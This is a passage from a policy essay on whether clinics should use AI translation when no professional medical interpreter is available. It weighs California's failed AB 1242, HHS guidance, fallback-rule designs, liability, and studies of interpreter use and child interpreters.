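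Asian Health Services, the bill's sponsor, described human review as a guardrail on the use of AI. CalMatters lists more than eighty organisations in support and none against. The supporters include legal aid offices, community clinics, AARP and a state council of the service employees' union, but no interpreters' association, so it is hard to dismiss the bill as interpreters protecting their fees. The clinics, however, were supporting a duty that would have fallen on the state and not on them.

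The Assembly passed the bill by 72 votes to 3 in June 2025, and two Senate policy committees approved it with no votes against. It then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines costs. The committee's *AB 1242 (Nguyen)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate of 8 to 10 million dollars a year, with further costs for other departments. The committee held the bill back in August 2025 and again on 13 August 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended. *Legislative Update*, from the association of California's counties (CSAC), describes the bills left behind as effectively dead. A 2024 bill to create a state language access office had stalled in the same way in the Assembly.

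AB 1242's author counted nearly 6.4 million Californians with limited English proficiency, so the agency's estimate comes to between $1.25 and $1.56 per person per year. That would have paid for staff, planning and translation in state departments, so it doesn't indicate what interpreting at every clinic visit would cost. The bill's failure also doesn't show what senators thought of the AI clause, which was a small part of a costly bill. But it supports the claim that the shortage is a choice, and it weakens the hope that a strict rule will produce the money, since legislators backed the principle almost unanimously but let the bill die when they had to fund it.

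### Who answers for a mistake

An agency can train and test a professional interpreter and take her off its list, and a patient she harms has somebody to sue. She can also stop the conversation when something seems wrong. Lopez Vera imagines a patient who uses an idiom to describe a tight chest. The software translates it literally as "discomfort", so the doctor hears nothing urgent and puts off further tests. A professional would have asked what the patient meant. Lopez Vera argues that software sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so neither the doctor nor the patient has any reason to stop.

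Her case is an illustration, not a measurement. A developer could build an AI interpreter that asks people to repeat or explain themselves, and a clinic would need to know how reliably the product it uses does so. Human interpreters don't always get the chance to ask. Nisar describes a "vocal box" problem, in which clinicians treat the interpreter as a device for converting words. Most interpreters in her study wanted a short briefing before the patient arrived, but fewer than half the clinicians agreed.

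It is much less clear who is responsible for an error by AI. Suppose the app turns fifteen milligrams into fifty and the woman takes the wrong dose. Kokorelias and colleagues write that clinicians, health organisations, developers and regulators might each bear some responsibility, and find that nobody has settled how to divide it. As Nguyen explains, the federal duty to offer a qualified interpreter falls on the provider, so a clinic cannot pass it to a software company. It is harder to establish who must compensate the woman. The clinic may blame the developer, the developer may point to terms of use that exclude medical care, and the doctor can truthfully say that he doesn't understand Vietnamese.

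A second California bill, AB 2575, deals with AI used for clinical decisions. According to the Legislature's analysis, it would prevent companies and hospitals that develop or deploy such AI from avoiding liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the software. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill, with amendments, on the day it held back AB 1242. Although the bill is not about interpreting, its reasoning fits interpreting even better, because a doctor who cannot understand the output has no opportunity to override it.

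When the real alternative is the daughter, however, accountability is a reason to prefer the app. Nobody can train a ten-year-old in medical vocabulary that afternoon, and nobody should discipline or sue her. If she leaves out a symptom because it frightens her, no one may ever find out, whereas an app can keep a transcript for a bilingual reader to check later. The privacy comparison is less one-sided. Lopez Vera warns that commercial systems often send speech to outside servers, where companies may store it or use it for training without the patient's knowledge. But if the daughter interprets, her mother has to say in front of her whether she might be pregnant, and then go home with her. Accountability is still a good reason for a clinic to prefer a professional to either of them, and for lawmakers to make the clinic liable for any app it uses.

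### A cheaper service for people with the least choice

Developers train translation systems on digitised text and speech, and Lopez Vera points out that these systems perform worst in Indigenous and other languages with little such material. These are often the languages for which interpreters are hardest to find. A clinic can probably find a Spanish interpreter quickly, and Spanish is also one of the languages that software handles best. So if clinics could use AI only where they had failed to reach a human, they would use it most in the languages where it is least reliable. Kokorelias and colleagues expect the risk of error to shift onto patients who already face barriers to care, such as refugees and migrants. Unequal funding would add to this shift, because well-funded hospitals would keep their interpreters while poor clinics used software instead.

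But two tiers already exist, and patients in the lower one rely on children to interpret, communicate by gesture, or have their conversations cancelled. A ban on AI removes an option only from patients whose clinics have no interpreters. It therefore widens the gap unless it leads somebody to pay for an interpreter, so the equality argument depends on the funding argument.

This reply is weaker for languages the software translates very poorly. A woman who goes home without a conversation at least knows that the doctor has not understood her, but a woman who gets a fluent mistranslation may act on it because she has no reason to doubt it. For such languages, having no interpreter could be safer than using the app, and a regulator would need accuracy figures for each language before allowing the app in it.

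The reply also doesn't fully answer Lopez Vera's point about normalising a lower standard. When a clinic uses a child as its interpreter, it breaks the federal rule, and a lawyer or community group can complain. Once the law accepts an app for patients who can't get an interpreter, those patients still get a lesser service, but their advocates can no longer call it a violation. A government that permits the app could avoid this by leaving the clinic's duty to provide an interpreter fully in force.

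## Allowing AI only when no human can be reached

A fallback rule is meant to allow the app while still requiring the clinic to provide an interpreter. The closest thing to such a rule in US federal policy is one paragraph of the letter HHS sent to health providers in December 2024.

HHS considered the case of an emergency medical technician who has to treat a patient with limited English urgently and has no other language help. It wrote that it "may be reasonable" for the technician to use machine translation while somebody finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the translation "as soon as practicable".

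The regulation behind the letter requires a qualified translator to review machine translation of critical text, but it sets no deadline. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, a roadmap for hospitals, take the regulation to mean review before the translation reaches the patient. The letter allows later review in an emergency. However, HHS stated in a footnote that the letter does not bind the public and only explains how the department interprets the law. HHS could withdraw the letter without the public comment period that changing the regulation normally requires.

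Some readers also take the letter to be stricter than it is. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a study of Californian providers for the California Health Care Foundation, cites the letter for the claim that AI cannot replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related contexts. The letter contains no such list, and treating a patient in an ambulance is clinical.

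### The relative, the child and the app

The regulation's own binding fallback rule covers people, not software. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, staff may rely on an untrained adult, or even a child, for a short time in an emergency.

| Who or what helps | When staff may rely on it | What has to follow | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adult | Imminent threat to someone's safety or welfare; no qualified interpreter immediately available; search under way | The interpreter who arrives confirms or supplements what the adult conveyed | Binding regulation |
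| Child | The same | The same | Binding regulation |
| Adult companion the patient asks for | Any visit where this is appropriate, if the patient asks in private with a qualified interpreter present | Staff document the request and the companion's agreement | Binding regulation |
| Machine translation | Urgent care; no other language help available; search under way | A qualified translator checks the output as soon as practicable | Guidance only |

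In an ambulance, then, a ten-year-old has firmer legal standing as an interpreter than the app. The regulators included an emergency exception in the ban on using relatives, but not in the machine translation paragraph, which they wrote with documents in mind. This does not mean they thought children interpret better. But a cautious ambulance service that reads only the binding text would find explicit permission to use the daughter and none to use the app. The letter does not tell a technician which to choose when both are available.

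The later check works better in the exception for people, because an interpreter who arrives while the patient is still there can ask what she understood and correct any mistakes. A translator who reads the app's output the next day may spot a wrong word but cannot tell whether the patient acted on it. A good fallback rule for AI would copy the exception for people and have a qualified interpreter contact the patient, by telephone if she has gone home.

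### From the unanswered call to the next morning

None of the emergency provisions covers the woman who has been dizzy for a week, because she faces no imminent threat. A fallback rule that covered her visit would have to settle several points the letter leaves open.

The rule would first need to define "not available". It might require staff to try two telephone services and wait ten minutes. Two contracts are realistic, since some companies already serve as a hospital's backup. Haynes notes, however, that vendors count a language as covered if they have any interpreters for it, even when few are available and waits are long. A contract that lists Vietnamese therefore doesn't show that an interpreter will answer, so a regulator could make clinics test their lines. The exception should also apply only when the failure is outside the clinic's control. The Code of Federal Regulations already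 requires clear, real-time audio and trained staff for remote interpreting, so a broken headset is the clinic's fault and should not count. A visit booked three weeks ahead should not qualify either, unless the clinic booked an interpreter who failed to appear.

The rule would also have to name the tool, because an app on the doctor's own phone may not meet privacy requirements. Google's free Translate app does not comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, according to Haynes, and Google does not sign the privacy agreement a clinic would need. An approved product on a clinic device avoids that problem and keeps a record.

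HHS advises clinics to warn patients about possible errors when a translation is too minor to need human review, but it doesn't mention a warning in its passage on emergencies, where a mistake could do far more harm. At little cost, a clinic can have a professional record a short message in each language, explaining that software will interpret, that it can make mistakes, and that the patient may refuse it or wait for a person. The woman could then consent without relying on the app or her daughter to explain what she was agreeing to.

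The rule would limit what the doctor may do during the visit. He could ask about tablets, pregnancy and warning signs, but would have to postpone any decision that could safely wait. Federal law doesn't draw that line. The civil rights lawyer Deeana Jang told Haynes that the rules require human involvement without clearly defining a "critical" conversation, so each health system decides for itself.

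The check afterwards is harder to secure for speech than for documents. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, compared three methods on discharge instructions in six languages. Professional linguists took an average of 16.8 minutes to translate a text from scratch and 7.1 minutes to correct a draft by ChatGPT-4o, and the corrected drafts were as good or better. Checking speech saves no time, because a reviewer who wants to catch "fifteen" misheard as "fifty" has to listen to the recording, and a twenty-minute visit takes at least twenty minutes to hear. Haynes puts telephone interpreting at roughly two to five dollars a minute. If a reviewer costs the same, checking the visit costs 40 to 100 dollars, about as much as an interpreter would have. A full check would therefore remove any financial reason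 to prefer the app, which is good for patients but also gives clinics a strong reason to skip the check.

Lopez and colleagues propose logging every translation, human or machine, as a single row of data containing the time, the model, its first draft, the final version, the language, the translator's identity and a flag for any harmful output. For a spoken visit, staff would also need to log when they called an interpreter, how long they waited and why they gave up.

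Finally, the permission has to end. In the ambulance, it ends when the interpreter joins the call. A clinic's general permission could lapse after a year, or whenever the developer changes the model, since a new version may handle Vietnamese better or worse. Lopez and colleagues recommend retesting after every significant update.

### Nights and rare languages in Contra Costa

Contra Costa Health, a county system east of San Francisco, already works with something close to a fallback rule. Haynes reports that it employs 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities, which together need more than a dozen languages, including Khmu, from Southeast Asia, and Mayan. Covering one language around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, so 11 interpreters could cover two languages, with fewer than three people left for all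 the others. The county also buys outside services, but staff describe dropped calls and old equipment. LanguageLine, the largest telephone service, could not supply interpreters for the languages some patients in the emergency and maternity departments spoke.

County policy requires a human to take part in all direct communication with patients. The AI tools being tested there draft written translations for people to correct. Clinicians have limited discretion in emergencies, for example to share laboratory results or treatment instructions when no interpreter is available.

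The discretion therefore covers some of the riskiest content, which is hard to avoid because a woman in labour may need her results at once. But the trial does little for the county's worst shortage, which is help with live speech at night. Drafting tools are for documents, which can wait until morning. County leaders still list night cover and rare languages among their unsolved problems. Haynes gives no figures on how often clinicians use their discretion or how it turns out.

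Software may not cover the rarest languages. LanguageLine, a telephone interpreting service, advertises more than 240 spoken languages, while the start-up Opalite Health advertises over 150 and another, Jaide Health, supports about 30. If a telephone service has no interpreter for a Khmu speaker, allowing AI helps only if some product handles Khmu well enough to be safer than gestures.

Asian Health Services, the Oakland clinic network that sponsored California's AB 1242, has a stricter policy. It lets AI draft forms and outreach material for staff to check, but all interpreting is done by humans. The network can do this partly because it has built its workforce around languages. It serves patients in 14 languages, and some 25 to 30 multilingual staff interpret as part of other jobs.

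### Sorting tasks by risk

Several proposals would decide in advance which tasks AI may do, instead of leaving the choice to a doctor with a patient waiting. Under the proposal by Lopez and colleagues, a hospital would start with what the software does well, such as routine Spanish discharge summaries. It would keep human translators for Korean surgical consent forms, and add languages and documents as its own tests justified them. Lopez and colleagues want HHS to set acceptable error rates and the conditions for using software without review, with standards that differ by language.

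There is evidence for sorting in this way. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) found that Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged a language model's translations of 100 emergency discharge instructions accurate. When Brewster and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o without human correction, its ratings were lowest in Armenian and Somali. Newer models have since replaced ChatGPT-4o, so a hospital would need current figures for each language. All these tests used written text, which has none of the accents, noise and interruptions of a consultation.

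Haynes offers a table with three levels, which she calls hypothetical:

- A human interpreter is mandatory for informed consent, end-of-life discussions, mental health visits, new cancer diagnoses, and emergencies such as stroke or sepsis.
- AI with human review is enough for preparing patients for a procedure, discharge instructions for complex conditions, and routine follow-up in primary care.
- AI alone is acceptable for appointments, directions, public education and portal messages about non-urgent matters.

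Haynes's table and the HHS letter conflict on emergencies. The table requires a human interpreter for a stroke patient, whereas the letter accepts machine translation because the patient cannot wait for one. Haynes sorts cases by how much harm an error could do, and HHS by how much harm a delay could do. A fallback rule needs to consider both. When a patient is consenting to a planned hip operation, an error could do serious harm and a delay would do little, so the clinic should wait for an interpreter. With a stroke, either could do serious harm, and using the app until an interpreter answers is better than losing the time. Booking a flu jab carries little risk either way.

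The dizzy woman's visit falls between these. As a routine consultation, it belongs on Haynes's middle level, where AI may support the conversation if the clinician can readily reach a human interpreter in case of doubt, but her doctor cannot. Her condition could perhaps wait a day, but probably not three weeks. The rule might let the doctor screen her for danger signs through the app and require him to arrange a call with an interpreter the next day, before she changes her dose.

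Other proposals would allow a tool only after it has met a standard of evidence. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* calls for randomised trials of voice systems that give treatment recommendations, and lighter studies for administrative work. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, wants clinicians to define critical failures before testing starts. The tool must then pass "non-compensatory safety gates", in which a high score in one area cannot make up for failure in another. In Hussein's imagined example, a Somali-language system that follows up patients after surgery does well on average but misses one warning sign, which could be enough to keep it out of use.

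An average score can hide a dangerous error. A system that translates 99 sentences perfectly and turns "allergic to penicillin" into "takes penicillin" scores 99%. But the gate's strictness depends on the length of the test. A system that misses one warning sign in every 200 would get through a 20-case test without a miss about nine times in ten, and through a 500-case test only about one time in twelve. So a rule with such a gate must also specify the number of cases, and human interpreters would fail a long enough test too. The gate also ignores the help patients would otherwise get. It could block that system at a hospital where relatives miss one warning sign in ten. Hussein calls the framework untested and proposes no universal thresholds, which leaves room to set the gate by comparison with the help that patients now get.

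### Whether the conditions would hold

The most common worry is that staff will treat interpreters as unavailable when they are only inconvenient to reach. Staff often skip interpreters they could reach, and an app that starts in seconds makes that easier. Jeffrey Miller, director of health equity at the Health Plan of San Joaquin, told Haynes that if cost and speed become the focus, quality will not get enough attention.

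Written conditions alone won't stop staff from using the app without first trying to reach an interpreter, but records could expose it. Telephone interpreting companies bill by the minute, so they have records of calls, and an approved app can log its sessions. An auditor who finds 300 app sessions and only 40 attempted calls knows that staff often didn't call first. A clinic could also set the app to start only after a call has waited ten minutes. Neither measure catches a doctor who uses a translation app on his own phone, and more doctors will do that if the approved app is too slow to open.

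The later check may fail without anyone noticing, because the patient has left and nobody is waiting for the result. Full scoring takes so long that Lopez and colleagues recommend it only periodically, perhaps monthly, on a representative sample. Suppose a clinic uses the app at 200 visits a month, ten of them with a serious error, and a translator reviews 20. On average the review finds one of the ten errors, which can reveal a problem with the software but leaves the other nine errors uncorrected. A better rule would use samples to supervise the software and have an interpreter call every patient whose visit involved a dose, an allergy or a new diagnosis. Reviewers can also become careless when the drafts are usually good, so Lopez and colleagues suggest asking translators now and then to justify leaving a sentence unchanged.

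Records are useful only if someone reviews them. When HHS wrote the 2024 regulations, it considered requiring clinics to collect more data about patients, including their language. It decided against this but kept its power to demand data from organisations it investigates (Federal Register, 2024). The department still acts on individual cases. In September the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department, a disability case that also concerned communication.

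Logs are most useful for showing patterns, for example that a hospital gives Vietnamese speakers software five times as often as Spanish speakers. Such a pattern is much weaker evidence under Title VI since HHS ended liability for disparate impact. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines the effect of that change on racial and ethnic disparities. Other bodies could use evidence of these patterns. Haynes recommends that California's contracts with Medicaid health plans require reports on the volume, languages and incidents of AI use. Lopez and colleagues want the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, to inspect machine translation as it already inspects other language services.

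A narrow emergency clause, by contrast, would cover too few patients, because most who go without language help are not in an emergency. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Sending a patient home with English instructions is not an imminent threat, so a clause limited to emergencies would not help the other 92%. A faster human check, like the one Brewster and colleagues tested, would help them more than any exception.

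Allowing AI to interpret speech at routine visits means dropping the emergency requirement, which brings back the risk that clinics will use AI because it is convenient. Requiring clinics to provide an interpreter quickly could limit that risk. Federal rules already require "timely" language help but set no time limit. A regulator could, for example, require an interpreter to answer within five minutes on 95% of calls in the ten most common local languages, and could count every AI session in those languages as a failure to meet that limit. Clinics that missed the target would be fined but could still use the app. Rare languages would need a different rule, such as an interpreter by appointment within two days, with the app allowed for anything that cannot wait that long.

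## What patients get when no professional interprets

The effect of a rule on AI interpreting depends on how many visits go ahead without a professional interpreter and what happens at those visits. Most of the counts come from emergency departments. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (Li, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies from English-speaking countries, spanning 1997 to 2025. In the 28 that could be combined, a professional interpreted at 29% of visits by patients who needed one.

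| Emergency visits | Share with a professional interpreter | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 20–38% |
| Children | 49% | 41–58% |
| Adults | 16% | 11–22% |
| United States | 33% | 24–43% |
| Other countries | 14% | 4–30% |

At a child's visit, the interpreter is often there for the parents. Li and colleagues suggest that parents may push harder for a child than patients do for themselves, or that staff take a language barrier more seriously when the patient is a child. They also suggest that the US figure is higher because hospitals there risk losing federal money under Title VI. But ten of the eleven studies behind the children's figure were American, so the difference between children and adults may explain part of the gap between countries.

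The confidence intervals describe only the average, and individual departments vary far more. Li and colleagues calculate that the figure for a new department could plausibly fall anywhere between 0% and 79%, so the 29% is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

Li and colleagues judged 13 of the 32 studies to be at high risk of bias and another 12 at moderate risk, often because the samples were small or because it was unclear how many eligible patients they had captured. Study quality made little difference to the pooled figure, which was 27% in both the strongest and the weakest studies. The choice of hospitals may matter more, because 30 of the studies each covered a single site and at least 24 took place at academic centres, which may have better interpreter services than small or rural hospitals. But patients who turned down an interpreter, or who saw a doctor who spoke their language,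 should not count as having missed out, and few studies recorded them. The true share among patients who needed and wanted an interpreter is probably somewhat higher than the studies suggest.

The share did not change significantly over nearly three decades. Twenty-six of the studies took place in the United States, where Title VI required language help throughout that time, so the legal duty alone did not produce a visible rise.

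A visit that counts as interpreted may be only partly interpreted. Li and colleagues describe a small study of an American adult emergency department in which professionals interpreted at 8 of 10 assessments by doctors but only 12 of 66 later reassessments. A patient there might describe her symptoms through an interpreter and then hear her results without one.

### Booked visits and discharge sheets

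Li and colleagues counted only professional interpreters, so their figures do not cover what the other 71% of patients got. *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care* (Chen, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea, using survey answers from 230 American primary care doctors who had patients with limited English. Of these doctors, 50.4% always or often used a professional interpreter, and 53.0% always or often used an ad hoc one. The two groups overlap, because a doctor may call a phone service for one patient and rely on another patient's son.

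Doctors differ widely in how often they use professional interpreters. About 28% of those in private practice regularly used one, compared with 68% in large medical groups. The share was 86% among doctors with ten years' experience or less and 30% among those with more than thirty years. Only 35.5% of the eligible doctors replied, and they reported their own habits, so some may have overstated how often they follow the recommended practice. These are shares of doctors, not of visits, so they can't be compared directly with the 29%.

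Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, examined the records of 100 patients who had stayed on the general medical wards of one New England hospital and preferred a language other than English. Of these patients, 8% had discharge instructions in their preferred language, while all 100 English speakers had instructions in English. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites the 8% figure, but Austad, Lee and colleagues did not study emergency patients.

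The 8% isn't that hospital's overall rate either, because Austad and colleagues took 20 patients from each of five language groups that were not equally common. Four of the 20 Spanish speakers had instructions in their own language, as did two of the Haitian Creole speakers, one Cape Verdean Creole speaker, one Vietnamese speaker and none of the 20 who spoke other languages. If most of the hospital's non-English-speaking patients speak Spanish, the overall rate would be closer to 20%.

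Emergency departments may do better. *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency discharges, found that 55% of patients who preferred a language other than English had written instructions in their preferred language, compared with 99% of English speakers. The instructions for 91% of English speakers listed the symptoms that should bring them back to hospital, compared with only 61% for the other patients. The need for translated instructions is real, but an argument for AI that assumes 92% of emergency patients go without them overstates it.

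### When an interpreter was a phone call away

A low rate of professional interpreting can mean that no interpreter was available or that nobody called one. The children's emergency department of the University Hospital of Bern, in Switzerland, pays for telephone interpreters, who are available around the clock. Buser, Gessler and colleagues (2022), in *The use of intercultural interpreter services at a pediatric emergency department*, phoned families within a week of their visits to assess their language skills, and identified 262 visits by families with limited German, French or English. Staff had used a professional interpreter at 11.0% of these visits before a training campaign and at 14.8% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

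Buser and colleagues also found that, of 163 families who had no professional interpreter, 36% had used an untrained one. The rest may have relied on gestures, a translation app or whatever language they shared with the staff. Of the 46 families who gave their untrained interpreter's age, nearly half (22) said the person was under 18. More than half of the 163 families would have liked a professional, but only about a quarter of all the families interviewed knew they could have one for free.

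A hospital in Kingston, Ontario, had a telephone interpreting service that offered more than 200 languages at any hour. Jimal, Chaplin and Walker (2022), in *Interpretation Services in a Canadian Emergency Department*, matched the service's invoices to emergency and urgent care records. Staff had used it at 118 of 37,500 visits (0.31%) by patients whose records listed a preferred language other than English. That figure overstates the shortfall, because almost a quarter of these patients preferred French, and many of those probably spoke good English too. Even among patients who preferred Arabic, though, staff used the service at only about 2% of visits. Of the sixteen doctors who answered a survey about why, four had never heard of the service, and seven of the other twelve said they didn't use it because a relative was available to interpret.

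Staff in hospitals like these seem to be short of time more than money. Jakobsson, Ventovaara and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreter use in Nordic paediatric oncology care*, surveyed 453 nurses and doctors at all 20 children's cancer centres in the Nordic countries. In urgent situations, 65% sometimes or often found that lack of time kept them from using an interpreter, and 45% reported the same for planned care. Money was never an obstacle for 81%, which suggests that most weren't being told to save on interpreters, though they may not see the budget decisions that determine how quickly they can reach one.

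Elsewhere, no interpreter is available. Brandenberger and colleagues write that many health services have no funding for interpreters, and that Canada's Charter of Rights guarantees an interpreter in court but not in a clinic. About 30% of the American doctors in Chen and colleagues' survey said that limited access to telephone interpreters affected their care of these patients at least sometimes, and about 70% said the same about too little time in the visit.

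A ban on AI takes away a patient's best available help only if no human interpreter could have been reached. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 patients at a hospital see a doctor without a professional interpreter, and that a phone service would have answered within a few minutes for 80 of them. Only the other 20 lose their best available help under the ban. The doctors of the 80 could have obeyed the ban and still given their patients something better than an app by calling the phone service. Supporters of AI who treat all 100 as people with no other option overstate the number of such patients fivefold.

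The 80 still went without an interpreter, though, and an available service did not help a mother in Bern who had never heard of it. If staff still don't call, a ban would leave her without the app as well. A fallback rule would not help her much either, because staff in Bern could usually reach an interpreter if they tried, so the rule would rarely permit the app. For patients like her, the choice between a ban, a fallback rule and open permission depends mainly on whether a hospital can get its staff to call an interpreter, or make calling easier.

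None of these studies recorded how often staff tried to reach an interpreter and failed, so the split between the 80 and the 20 is unknown. It surely varies by language and time of day. The county system in Contra Costa could not find interpreters for some maternity patients, while most of the Bern families spoke languages that telephone services commonly offer.

### Patients who would rather have a relative

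In Chen and colleagues' survey, 77.8% of doctors said that patients' own preferences, such as turning down a professional or wanting a relative to interpret, affected care at least sometimes. A ban on AI would not harm a patient who truly prefers to have her adult sister interpret, because she would probably turn down the app too, and the US rule already has an exception for adult companions.

But doctors and patients describe these preferences differently. Most of the Bern families without an interpreter had wanted one. A patient who says "my daughter can do it" may not know that a professional is free, or may want to avoid a wait. She may also overrate her grasp of the language. Of the Bern parents whom the researchers placed at the second-lowest of six proficiency levels, 77% rated themselves at least one level higher. A doctor who only asks "do you need an interpreter?" will therefore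 miss many people who do.

Distrust of strangers can lead people to resist professional interpreters. *Interpreter Child Syndrome Leading to Parentification and Anxiety in a Refugee Girl* (Yolal Karimov, 2025) describes the mother of a Syrian refugee family in Istanbul who at first resisted them, partly because she did not trust them and partly to keep family matters private. Among doctors in Chen and colleagues' survey, 30% said that concerns about the accuracy of professional interpreting affected their care at least sometimes.

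### What interpreting does to children

In Istanbul, a nine-year-old girl interpreted for her family for 10 to 15 hours a week, including at her mother's gynaecological and mental health appointments. She developed headaches, stomach pains and anxiety, and was missing about 40% of her school days. Her doctors arranged professional interpreters, told the family to stop bringing her to her mother's appointments, and gave her therapy. Six months later she was hardly interpreting at all, and her anxiety score had fallen from 18 to 8 on a scale where 11 or more indicates a problem. Because she largely stopped interpreting and began therapy at about the same time, nobody can tell how much each contributed, and a single case can't show how common such harm is.

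In an earlier paper from the Nordic survey, *Communication across language barriers in Nordic paediatric oncology care* (2025), Jakobsson, Ventovaara and colleagues reported that about half of the nurses and a quarter of the doctors sometimes or often had a child interpret when they had no interpreter. In a children's cancer ward, that child may be the patient or the patient's brother or sister. Norway prohibits the use of children as interpreters in dealings with the authorities, yet about 30% of the nurses surveyed there sometimes or often relied on one. The Swedish figure was twice as high, but the Danish one was close to Norway's, so the ban may not explain the difference between Norway and Sweden.

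The best summary of the effects on children is *Language Brokering and Immigrant-Origin Youth's Well-Being* (Shen, Seo and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 65 studies with 17,791 participants. Language brokering means everyday translating and interpreting by family members. Young people who did it more often had slightly worse family relationships and emotional wellbeing, with a correlation of −0.10 in each case. How often a child interprets therefore accounts for about 1% of the differences in wellbeing between children. How the young people felt about the task mattered more, with correlations of up to 0.29. Those who felt proud of it tended to do better, and those who felt burdened or embarrassed tended to do worse.

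These correlations do not prove that interpreting caused the problems. A family in difficulty may lean on its children more, and an anxious teenager may find any duty a burden. The participants were nearly 17 on average, and the studies covered interpreting in situations ranging from newspapers to restaurants, so the average results may not apply to a ten-year-old who has to tell her mother about a tumour. Subramoney (2025), in *Cultural Brokering in Immigrant Families*, argues that the experience depends on the demands of the situation, which would help explain why findings vary.

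Adults who interpreted as children describe both harm and benefit. Nevado Llopis, Foulquié Rubio and Pelea (2026), in *¡No tenemos intérpretes!*, interviewed 11 people in Spain who had interpreted in health care when they were young, most of them from before their teens. One woman, who began at eight or nine, recalled a doctor bluntly warning her father that things would end badly for him, and said she had dreaded having to tell him he was dying. Others remembered being afraid of making mistakes, a risk that neither their parents nor the doctors seemed to consider. Yet all 11 said that interpreting had raised their self-esteem, and none seemed to regret it. Six later studied translation and interpreting at university. Some were the researchers' former students, so the group probably leans towards people who enjoyed interpreting.

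The 14 Australians Narchal and Hembrow interviewed for *Hidden care* (2024) were more ambivalent. Several said they had lost part of their childhood or had to grow up too quickly, but also described the work as a way to help the family. They also kept information from their parents to protect them. This is a clinical problem as well as a burden on the child, because the parent may never hear news that the child finds too upsetting to pass on.

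There is good reason to keep children from interpreting bad news or intimate questions, and from serving long-term as the family's interpreter. The evidence that interpreting at one ordinary visit harms a child is much weaker. An advocate of AI can fairly count sparing the child as a benefit of the app, but should count it as a large benefit only in the more serious cases.

Nevado Llopis and colleagues offer clinicians a checklist for deciding whether to use a child as an interpreter. The clinician should look first for a professional, then a bilingual health worker, then a bilingual adult, and turn to a child only if none of these is available and the child is willing. Even then, the clinician should not use the child if she is too young to understand the subject, if she lacks the vocabulary, if the information could upset her, or if either she or the patient would be embarrassed. The sequence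 does not include translation software. The question about pregnancy would probably rule out the dizzy woman's ten-year-old daughter. The doctor would then have no one to interpret, and the alternative to the app would be gestures.

### What patients want from people and from software

Patients who have considered both AI and human interpreters tend to want each for different purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026), researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, showed 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients simulated post-surgery consultations with an AI interpreter and with a human interpreter on video. The patients liked AI for quick, routine exchanges because it was fast and private and let them talk to the clinician directly. They preferred the human for emotional, complicated or high-stakes conversations. They worried that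 AI would miss dialect and cultural context, and that video interpreting would cause delays and distort messages.

For *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (2025), Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues interviewed 20 caregivers who used 11 languages besides English, and 22 clinicians from a children's hospital, in the summer of 2024. The caregivers wanted software for talking to nurses, for simple questions, and for evenings and weekends, when interpreters seemed harder to get. Both groups wanted instant translation of documents. One Mandarin speaker thought some people might be more comfortable discussing sensitive matters without a third person present, but also called AI "cold" and humans "warm".

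Both groups also feared that hospitals would cut human services once they had AI, and wanted proof of accuracy before relying on it. The Mandarin speaker pointed out that a caregiver cannot tell whether Google Translate is right. Another caregiver, a Pashto speaker, said that some people cannot read or write their own language, so a text-only app is no use to them.

These are small groups of volunteers. The surgical patients all spoke Spanish, which software handles relatively well, and they watched demonstrations instead of using the tool for their own care. They were comparing AI with a human interpreter on video. Their answers can help a hospital decide which visits to keep for its interpreters, but they don't show whether a patient with no interpreter would choose the app over having her daughter interpret or coming back next week.

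### The app already in the room

Many families have already chosen to use translation apps. In Ficerai-Garland and colleagues' study, a Pashto-speaking parent took a daughter with severe tooth pain to the doctor, could not get an interpreter, and put everything into Google Translate, calling it "our only option". A Spanish speaker photographed medicine instructions to learn how much to give her child and how often, and a Kinyarwanda speaker used the app for forms at the front desk.

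Clinicians also use Google Translate. One paediatrician relied on it for written material when the hospital had no translated version, and hoped that an interpreter would be able to check the result. An intensive care doctor had several times switched to the app mid-conversation because the telephone interpreters were inaudible or the patients' answers made no sense. Officially, families like these had a professional interpreter. A fallback rule would need to cover such calls, since an inaudible interpreter is hardly better than none.

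Health workers elsewhere also use translation apps. Among Nordic cancer staff, web translation was the most common aid besides a person, and Brandenberger and colleagues write that many health facilities already use translation apps unofficially. Most free and charitable clinics in the American survey used Google Translate. None of this research measures how many visits depend on an app, and interviews with a few dozen people cannot establish a rate.

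A hospital that bans AI interpreting may keep an approved product off its own devices, but it can't easily stop doctors from using an app on their own phones, and it can't control what patients use on theirs. A regulator may therefore have to compare the approved tool with a free app that leaves the hospital no record, comes with no privacy agreement, and has not been tested by the hospital in the patient's language. Brandenberger and colleagues advise hospitals that discover informal use to revisit their language policies, train staff in the risks, and provide a private version of the software on secure servers.

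The same habit also shrinks the benefit that supporters of AI can claim. If a hospital approved a tool, a family that already uses Google Translate would be switching from one translation app to another, so the gain would depend on how much better the approved one is.

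## How many mistakes each kind of help makes

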